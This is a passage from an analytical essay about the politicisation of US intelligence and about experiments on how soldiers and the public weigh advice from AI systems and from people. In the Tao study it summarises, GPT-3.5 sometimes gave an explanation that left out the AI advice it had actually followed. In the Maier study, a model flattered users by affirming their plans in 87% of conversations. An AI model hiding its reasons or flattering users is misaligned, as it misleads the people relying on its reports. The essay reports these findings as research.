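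Analysts can be biased, and Directive 203 forbids both them and their superiors to shape analysis for a political agenda. A correction is easier to trust when outsiders can check the reason for it. They can partly do so for the CIA's retractions, because anyone can read three of the papers. They cannot do so for the dismissals, because Gabbard's office never published the complaints or identified a biased passage. Kent's email of April 3 also counts against the benign reading, because someone asking to include new evidence would not normally mention protecting the President from the document.

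Nobody outside Gabbard's office can prove why she removed Collins. But other analysts did not need proof to draw a conclusion from the timing.

### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump declared the nuclear program "completely and fully obliterated". A preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that the strikes had set the program back by only a few months. The report leaked, and Trump rejected it.

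Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that analysts had written the report a day and a half after the strikes, when by their own account they needed weeks to gather the data, according to *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC report. They had low confidence in it and had not coordinated it with other agencies. These are good reasons to give a report little weight. Hegseth was at least arguing about the evidence, though in public and after the President had already announced his conclusion.

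Two months later Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Associated Press confirmed the firing with a White House official and two other people (*Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran*, 2025). Townhall's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth Fires DIA Director Following Iran Strike Report* says the Pentagon had given no detailed reason and gives the reported ground as a "loss of confidence". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a "loyalty test" (*Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, 2025).

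The link between the report and the firing is therefore an inference, though a natural one. Hegseth had dismissed other senior officers, and he may have lost confidence in Kruse for another reason. If the report was the reason, the objections to it would hardly justify the punishment, since the analysts had disclosed its weaknesses and Directive 203 requires them to explain their uncertainty. An agency head who sees a colleague fired after a candid low-confidence report might reasonably wait for complete data before sending anything, and by then the decision may already have been made.

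### What analysts wrote before the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Curlee connects the war to the dismissals. She writes that, with analysis "shut out, punished, or ignored", the White House seemed blindsided when Iran proved willing to close the Strait of Hormuz and when the regime survived the death of its supreme leader. She calls such crises foreseeable but says "no one was willing to forecast" them.

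In February 2026, the National Intelligence Council completed an assessment that forecast the regime would probably survive. According to two people familiar with the document, the council concluded that neither limited airstrikes nor a longer campaign would be likely to bring a new government to power, even if the current leaders were killed (Fortune, 2026). Daily Herald's *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime*, which cites three sources, dates the report to about a week before the war. Collins's old council was still writing unwelcome conclusions nine months after his removal.

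The White House would not say whether Trump had seen that report before ordering the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *US intel assessment before war said assault on Iran unlikely to topple* (2026). He may have read it and decided that the war was worth fighting even without regime change, or he may never have received it. Curlee's words "shut out" and "ignored" could therefore still be accurate. Her stronger claim, that the dismissals had frightened analysts into silence, does not hold for the one warning that is public.

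Curlee does not describe what analysts wrote or failed to write about the Strait of Hormuz. She had left the National Security Council the year before, so her view that the White House was surprised is an outside impression. Her account of the request for the Tren de Aragua assessment deserves more weight than her reading of the war, because she witnessed that request directly. She also told Reuters that the administration had fired her for being transgender, so she has a personal grievance as well as long experience.

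### Fewer joint assessments and warier analysts

Banco and Landay (2026) offer broader evidence in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, a Reuters report of November 2026 that draws on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. They report that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, amid a feud with Gabbard's office, and that the council's output slowed. Gabbard's office, which had accused lawmakers of leaking, also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the 2025 strikes on Iran and again after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

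Officials dispute part of this. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to the historical trend. According to a longer version of the story, the CIA has begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months (Banco and Landay). Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August 2026, has resumed briefing Congress on election threats. Five of the reporters' sources said none of the council's assessments since the CIA's withdrawal had focused on the war in Iran. That is hard to reconcile with the February report, unless they meant the war after it had started.

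The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that about 20 people had left the council or been forced out, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Curlee and Feinberg place most of the blame on Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who ran ODNI for part of that summer. There is an innocent explanation for some of these cuts too. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had argued that ODNI had "grown far beyond its original mandate" and should return staff to their home agencies (CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*).

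A weaker council matters to dissenters because they can add a footnote only if there is a joint document. If each agency sends its own paper, a leader may never see two views side by side. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". A human-only cell would then be one more small source for a leader to choose from.

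There is little evidence on whether analysts still dare to disagree. Two former officials and one current official told Reuters, without naming the topics, that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The CIA's ombudsman also surveys its analysts every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes Shane Harris of The Atlantic, who reports that the latest survey shows a significant rise since Trump returned to office in the number who worry that political influence is undermining objectivity.

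The survey is voluntary, the CIA has not published it, and Harris could not establish how many people answered. Worried analysts may have been more eager to reply, or more afraid to. An analyst could also worry about objectivity and still write an unwelcome report rather than withhold a judgment, as the analysts who wrote the Iran report did.

### A cell whose members everyone knows

The council's memo and the DIA's report were official products with institutions behind them, not dissents in the strict sense, and no AI system is known to have offered the President a more fluent alternative. Trump still rejected both. A human-only cell could therefore produce a faster and more polished assessment than an AI-assisted one and still fail if the leader did not want its conclusion.

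These episodes show what can happen but not how often, though, because they are a skewed sample. They became public through leaks, lawsuits and firings, and a quiet meeting at which a president accepted bad news would leave no such trail.

Curlee distinguishes four kinds of politicisation: ordering a change of conclusion, hinting at the desired answer, selecting convenient reports, and retaliating against people who write inconvenient ones. Retaliation is a particular danger for a cell because it might have only six members, whom everyone in the building can name, while an assessment agreed by many agencies has many authors. An intelligence career depends on a security clearance, and Gabbard publicly revoked 37 clearances in August 2025. Officials who sign an AI-assisted assessment can also lose their jobs, but a small cell would be easier to abolish, and its members would know that.

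Fear reduces dissent at the first stage, when analysts decide whether to write down a disagreement. In the earlier invented example, leaders weighed about 41 of 100 disagreements. If fear halved the share that analysts wrote down, from 80% to 40%, leaders would weigh only about 20, even if every later stage worked as well as before. They would see fewer objections and might well conclude that the analysts had come to agree.

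Curlee proposes several laws to reduce that fear. Congress would put the analytic standards into statute, since a DNI can rewrite a directive. A director who recalled or substantially revised an assessment would have to give written reasons, inform the intelligence committees and preserve the dissents, "so that directors may overrule their analysts, but not in the dark". If a DNI removed the council's chair, Congress would receive written notice and the ombuds would conduct an independent review. An analyst who lost a clearance could appeal to a panel whose decision would bind the agency.

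The ombuds would need more independence for this to work. Curlee calls the current arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", because the ombuds reports to a deputy of the DNI. She would give the post the protections of an inspector general and direct access to Congress. Curlee and Feinberg report that one of Pulte's first acts was to fire the head of mission integration, apparently the official the ombuds reports to.

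These proposals would make it safer to write a dissent and harder for a director to suppress one. A president could still leave a dissent unread without having to explain why. Curlee herself thinks it fair to doubt that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

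## Experiments on soldiers who receive advice from machines

Legal protection for dissenters cannot change how a leader regards the assessment they dispute. A leader may trust a partly machine-made assessment too much or too little, and military personnel have made both mistakes with fatal results. In 2003 failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

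A few accidents cannot show which mistake is more common. Researchers have tried to find out by giving advice from a machine to soldiers, cadets and members of the public and seeing whether they take it.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only those in cities.

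Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Friendly and enemy planes differed in the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants first completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten scenarios that followed, they saw only part of the plane and had either ten or seven seconds to decide. In the five harder scenarios, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

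After a participant answered, an adviser offered its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them, and whether it was right or wrong. In a control condition, participants learned that the team could not be reached and received no advice.

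As Horowitz and Kahn expected, people's reliance on the AI depended on how much they already knew about the technology. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The sample contained few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both of the survey's questions about how AI works.

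A head of government who uses a chatbot every day but has never had to learn how it fails might belong to the over-reliant group, though this is a guess because the experiment was not about heads of government. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by pointing out that fairly junior military personnel identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House." That is a good reason to trust the result for radar operators and to be careful about applying it to presidents.

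### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered them a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets who took part with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

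| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (paper's text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice (paper's summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
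| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted, wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two sets of overall switching rates without explaining why they differ. Cadets switched about 60% as often as the public in both sets, so that comparison does not depend on which set is used. The absolute rates are too uncertain to quote with much confidence. The figures for different kinds of adviser match the lower set.

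Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to cover every easy round with an AI adviser, including the half or so in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The last row of the table is more informative because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The cadets' rate there is still less than half the public's.

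Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, and conclude that people discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This finding looks doubtful. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject it nearly nine times in ten. But they had identified 77% of the practice planes correctly without help, so correct advice would usually have matched their own judgment.

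The count apparently includes cadets who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed, even though they rejected no advice. The public's figure has the same problem. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment provides useful evidence of how often people gave in to bad advice, but little evidence of how often they resisted good advice.

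### Why cadets were harder to mislead

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, probably explains the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and about 14% of them answered both knowledge questions correctly. They were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree.

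However, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for the other factors. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, it should have predicted this, so another difference between them and the public may matter more. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They were also mostly men, and they did the task three years later, after ChatGPT had made the weaknesses of AI much better known.

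They were also much better at identifying planes. The public scored 52% in practice, about chance for a choice between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias may have been sensible. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

A leader with two contradictory papers may be more like the members of the public who guessed than like the cadets, since few presidents can judge a centrifuge rotor or read a satellite image. If skill at the task protected the cadets, leaders have little such protection on technical questions.

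### The effect of saying that an adviser is well tested

Whether the adviser was human or machine made no significant difference to the cadets, but the description of its testing did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Young, university-educated members of the public barely responded to the description, but the full sample of 9,000 switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested.

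The cadets gave an analyst no extra credit for being human, so labeling a cell's paper "human" may not make leaders more likely to consider it. A label such as the "machine-generated" border on the geospatial agency's products might also have little effect on readers like the cadets, unless it included information about how often such products had been right.

A human-only cell would do better to show its record. But participants in the experiment read a single sentence about testing, which they had no reason to doubt, and a new cell would have no past judgments to support such a sentence. An AI model would have an advantage because its developers can test it on thousands of old questions in an afternoon, while six analysts might produce a dozen dissents in a year. A model's results on old questions may not show how well it will judge a new crisis, but a busy leader might overlook this.

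### Strikes on a replica targeting system

Israel's army has reportedly used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets in Gaza. Many legal scholars feared that the officers who approve strikes would accept such proposals without scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

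*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested the fear in two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, especially in scenarios involving high collateral damage."

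*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Some participants received intelligence from human officers and others from the system. Those who received it from the officers were more willing to approve a strike, and the gap was widest when many civilians might die. More detailed information made the gap disappear. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations. He does not say how large the gap was.

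This study compares a machine with a human, which is the comparison that matters for a human-only cell. The result is encouraging on its face. If leaders resemble these soldiers, they would give a judgment somewhat more weight because people had made it, at least when lives were at stake.

There are three reasons to expect less than that. First, the human officers in the experiment were the normal source of intelligence, and nobody had contradicted them. A cell would be disputing the official view, which would usually have human officials' names on it too. Second, the preference for humans disappeared when participants saw more of the information behind the recommendation. A well-sourced AI-assisted assessment would supply plenty of such information, perhaps more than the cell's paper. Third, refusing the strike was the cautious choice in these scenarios, so distrust of the machine and ordinary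 reluctance to kill civilians both favoured refusal. A leader deciding whether a neighbour is about to invade has no choice that is so obviously the cautious one.

The finding about automation bias is also narrower than it sounds, because the study compared approval of the machine's proposals with approval of the officers' proposals. This comparison would not reveal whether participants trusted both too much. Lower approval of the machine's proposals does not prove that the soldiers were wrong to be warier of it, since that depends on how accurate the two sources are. A soldier might also reasonably prefer an officer because an officer can answer questions and take responsibility for a mistake.

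A survey may make people more careful than they would be at work. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. Someone taking a survey can think about each of a handful of scenarios, but might not think about each target after months of receiving fifty a day. A leader who receives AI-assisted updates every morning and finds them sound for a year could also stop thinking about each one.

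### When people can see for themselves

In 2024, in work for the Australian Army's research centre, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put participants in simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot. For some decisions, they had help from "vision AI", software that tracks objects on a screen and labels them as, for example, a person or a vehicle. The software had no significant effect on the participants' choices, so *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports neither bias nor aversion.

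The researchers limit this conclusion to fairly simple scenes in which people feel confident of what they see. Those conditions probably explain the result, because a "person" label adds little for someone who is already looking at a person. This result and the cadets' resistance to bad advice suggest that machines influence people less when people can check the answer themselves.

Leaders can seldom check such advice themselves. During the dispute over Soviet missiles, Eisenhower could not look at Siberia himself, and Bush would have needed an engineer to tell him what the wall thickness of Iraq's tubes implied. If being able to check the advice keeps people from relying too much on machines, these experiments may overstate how independent a leader would be.

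### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied people much closer to senior command. In October 2023 he surveyed officers, most of them aged 36 to 55, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The services will choose generals and admirals from the officers educated there.

Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which researchers vary several features of a description at once to measure how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how much control humans kept, who regulated it, and how many civilians and soldiers lived or died as a result. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

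Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a gap of a little under half a point on the original scale. It averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect. The highest number of deaths reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. International regulation added about 0.09 compared with no regulation. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes.

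Average trust ratings were above the middle of the scale for most kinds of system, but one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The same officer added that AI was a big part of the future.

The survey's scenario described an Army technology on the battlefield, with platforms, strikes and casualties, and no officer read an intelligence assessment. Lushenko nevertheless presents the results as evidence about leaders' strategic decisions, such as whether to fight, arguing that attitudes to AI probably carry over from one level of war to another. Lushenko suggests that doubters repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. That would be worth doing, because an officer who wants a human to approve a missile strike may not object to a paper that a language model drafted, particularly when a human has signed it.

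Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. The West Point cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, but when identifying planes, they took advice from an AI about as often as from a person.

Lushenko's results agree with the cadets' in one respect, since both groups responded to information about performance, whether the researchers called it precision or testing. This suggests that military readers would care more about how often a source is right than about what kind of source it is.

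### A false alarm of nuclear attack

The clearest case of deference comes from a student thesis. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an experiment with 113 people, most of whom reported no significant relevant expertise. Each went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

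Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI and 9.1% of those who had earlier seen the AI raise a plainly unreasonable alarm. These percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about eight extra launches.

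Participants could read every indicator that the AI had supposedly used, so its assessment gave them a judgment but no new facts. Suppose someone read the indicators and thought a launch was 10% likely. Participants tended to strike when they put the chance of a launch above about 61%. To reach 61% by averaging their own estimate with the AI's 67%, that person would have to give the AI's estimate about nine-tenths of the weight, and four successes are weak evidence for trusting it that much.

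It is uncertain whether people deferred because the adviser was a machine, since Tao had no group that received the same warning from a human expert. Tao points out that people might have deferred to a human just as readily. If so, the experiment shows the influence of a confident adviser with a good recent record, and "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect.

Tao's result can be consistent with the one from Israel because Tao compared a machine's advice with no advice, while *Black Box Warfare* compared it with a human's. A person can trust a machine too much and a human officer even more. This would be mildly good news for a human-only cell, because the leader would overrate the AI-assisted assessment but might overrate the cell as well.

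In Tao's experiment, one earlier failure was enough to remove the AI's influence. Leaders may react similarly. Eisenhower distrusted the Air Force's missile figures partly because he remembered its bomber figures. Tao recommends training operators with simulated failures, and training for leaders could use past AI-assisted assessments that were well written but wrong. However, the experiment did not test whether people who had seen a failure would also ignore a correct warning. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which a single failure increased distrust even of systems that were normally very reliable. A leader who has seen one bad assessment might overrate every dissent.

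Tao also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each in every condition. Without the AI's warning, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With a warning from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the indicators and left out the AI's advice. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result is a reason for caution about using one AI system to check another, since the second could repeat the first's advice while appearing to give the leader an independent opinion. A human-only cell that had not seen the AI's answer could not be influenced by it in this way.

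### Advice that arrives second

None of these experiments gave participants two written assessments and asked which to believe. The table shows what the machine's advice was compared with in each experiment.

| Study | What the machine competed with | What participants could check |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | The participant's own first answer | The plane's features, in easy rounds |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Human officers' intelligence, which other participants saw | More in some versions than in others |
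| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The participant's own view of the scene | The scene |
| Tao | The participant's own reading of the indicators | All 25 indicators |
| Lushenko | Nothing, as officers only rated descriptions | Nothing |

The aircraft experiments may be more informative about the cell than about the machine. In them, the participant forms a view and then hears from an adviser who may disagree. In the example of the two-day crisis, the cell is in the adviser's position because its paper arrives second.

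Advisers who disagreed with a cadet's first answer usually failed to change it. Because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, it contradicted about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. If cadets changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 28% of disagreements on the paper's higher figure and about 13% on the lower one. A leader might be less attached to an assessment someone else wrote than the cadets were to their own answers. But a leader who has already discussed that assessment with the cabinet has more to take back than a cadet who clicked a button ten seconds earlier.

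Presidents also decide under different conditions from the soldiers in these experiments. They have hours or days, can ask questions, and usually have advisers in the room. The extra time should help them examine a machine's reasoning, but advisers who have all read the same AI-assisted assessment could reinforce its conclusions. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams, but their aim is to learn whether an organisation's procedures make people trust AI more than they should.

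A cell would be most valuable when the main assessment is falsely reassuring, as Israel's was before October 2023. Researchers call failing to act because a system raised no alarm an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In Tao's final crisis the machine raised a false alarm, and in *Black Box Warfare* people decided whether to approve strikes. Only the aircraft task included false reassurance, in rounds when an adviser called an enemy plane friendly, but the published results do not separate those rounds from the others.

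Leaders may be less willing to overrule a reassuring assessment than an alarming one. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A leader who accepts an assessment that the tanks are on exercise can wait, and can cite an official paper if they cross the border. To act on the cell's warning, the leader would have to mobilise an army on a minority's advice, and would take the blame alone if no attack came.

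## Experiments on written advice from language models and from people

The participants in those experiments mostly judged a picture, a proposed target or a table of indicators, and the machine's advice was short. A leader reads an argument in prose, which language models are unusually good at producing. In several recent experiments, people discussed a question with a model or another person, or read what one of them had written, and then decided what to believe or do. The models often influenced people considerably. It is less clear how much of that influence came from the writing itself, because the models usually also wrote more and drew on more knowledge than the people they were compared with.

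### How far advice moves someone

Psychologists often measure the influence of advice by asking for an estimate before and after it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister thinks an invasion is 20% likely, reads a paper in which a human-only cell puts the chance at 70%, and moves to 30%. The minister has moved 10 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the weight given to the advice is 0.2. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the minister adopted the cell's figure. If the minister and the cell have read the same reports and are equally good judges, the sensible weight is about 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates.

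The measure is a better guide to whether a leader followed a dissent than to whether the leader heeded it, because a weight of 0 does not prove that the minister ignored the paper.

It also gets harder to use when there are two advisers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who hears from an adviser and also consults an AI assistant. The important quantity in the model is the weight the person gives the assistant compared with the adviser and their own prior judgment. An experimenter cannot work out that weight from a single final estimate. Suppose a minister starts at 40%, an AI-assisted assessment gives 10%, the cell says 70%, and the minister ends at 34%. The minister could have given the assessment a weight of 0.2 and ignored the cell, or given the assessment 0.5, the cell 0.3 and the first estimate 0.2. To tell these apart, an experimenter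 would have to vary the assessment and the cell's paper separately across many readers.

### How often a model wins an argument

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and counted how often participants ended up giving that answer.

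In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online talked to either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. Across all conversations, they ended with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the person already thought. The final conversation is a better guide to how people respond to dissent, because the adviser always disagreed with them. When the published results are weighted by group size, people ended that conversation with the model's answer about 71% of the time and the human adviser's about 48% of the time.

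The model's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', with a median of 237 characters against 56. The model used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. Its advice therefore had more content as well as smoother wording.

Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's record in the first four conversations. The table shows how often the adviser then won the fifth.

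| Experiment and adviser | Right every time before | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model, correct answers revealed | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model, answers not revealed | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model, answers revealed | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: model, answers not revealed | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: model, answers revealed | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, answers revealed | 51% | 45% | not tested |

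The rows differ in difficulty. In the first two experiments, the person felt unsure about the last question. In the third, the person was confident and correct, and the model had to argue for the wrong answer.

In the fourth experiment, only the model clearly did better after a good record than after a mixed one. Its success was 35 points higher after four right answers, while the 6-point difference for human advisers could easily be chance. The model had already won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and the planned comparison found no reliable rise from there to the 90% it won after four right answers. Jones and colleagues think that trust in the model starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes. However, a later comparison, which matched how often the advice was true, did find a rise, from 74% to 90%, so it is still unclear whether a good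 record raises trust in the model above its starting level.

This looks discouraging for a human-only cell that hopes to win readers by being right. But the human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for the model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may give an adviser little credit for a right answer defended with a silly reason. Analysts who know their subject should do better, although a correct dissent with a weak explanation could also get little credit.

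Human advisers had one possible advantage over the model, which is that their success depended more on whether they were right. They won 65% of the final arguments when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, whereas the model won 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The difference between those two gaps is not statistically significant. If it is real, a person's persuasiveness is better evidence of being right than a model's is.

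Among people who never learned the correct answers, a model that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same thing. Leaders often wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, as with Iraq's tubes, and sometimes never find out. Their confidence in a regular stream of AI-assisted papers may therefore depend little on how accurate the papers have been.

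In the third experiment, some people read only one line stating the model's answer instead of having a conversation. The model's answer prevailed 17% of the time in that form, compared with 42% after a conversation. The page that President Bush reportedly read about Iraq similarly stated two agencies' disagreement without giving their reasons. The experiment does not show whether people were responding to the reasons or to the chance to ask questions, but either way, a dissent seems likely to be much less persuasive when reduced to one line.

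### A donation that neither adviser changed

People can also rate an adviser highly without changing what they do. In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experimenters truthfully told those with an adviser which kind they had.

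Participants rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure, a large difference. "Prefer" in the paper's title refers to these ratings, not to a choice between advisers, since each participant had only one. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers.

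Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the advice may still have had an effect. The figures are compatible with the model having lowered donations by about £10 compared with no advice, or raised them by about £1.

When they suggested an amount, the model and the human advisers also recommended almost the same one, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to what the user wanted. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and both almost never challenged the user openly.

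The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react to an adviser who contradicts them. It does show that a leader's praise for a briefing is weak evidence of the briefing's influence. Participants also tended to rate advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. If leaders do the same, they may suspect the motives of anyone who dissents, however well the dissent is written.

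The results of Jones and colleagues are probably closer to the cell's situation, because the advisers took a side and the questions had right answers, whereas how much to give to charity depends mainly on what a person values.

### Trusting one's own judgment too much

Other people have changed their judgments too little in response to AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The experimenters had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

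In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. People added useful information of their own when the AI was unsure. But when it put the chance that a statement was true below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Agarwal and colleagues examined whether people underrated the AI or overrated their own knowledge. They estimated how strongly participants reacted to each source and compared this with what the evidence justified. Participants gave the AI about the right weight but gave too much to what they had found or remembered themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

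These results conflict less with those of Jones and colleagues than they appear to, because people may resist a number given alone but still be persuaded by several paragraphs of reasons. GPT-4o gave a number without an argument, and the one-line answers in the earlier experiment also persuaded few people.

This kind of overconfidence does not depend on who the adviser is. A leader who overrates a personal hunch will give too little weight to both the human-only cell and the AI-assisted assessment. In that case, neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion would explain why the cell's dissent failed.

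People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. The effect on the quality of their information was small in this experiment, but a leader who has already read a confident assessment may look less carefully at the evidence in a later dissent.

### What good writing adds

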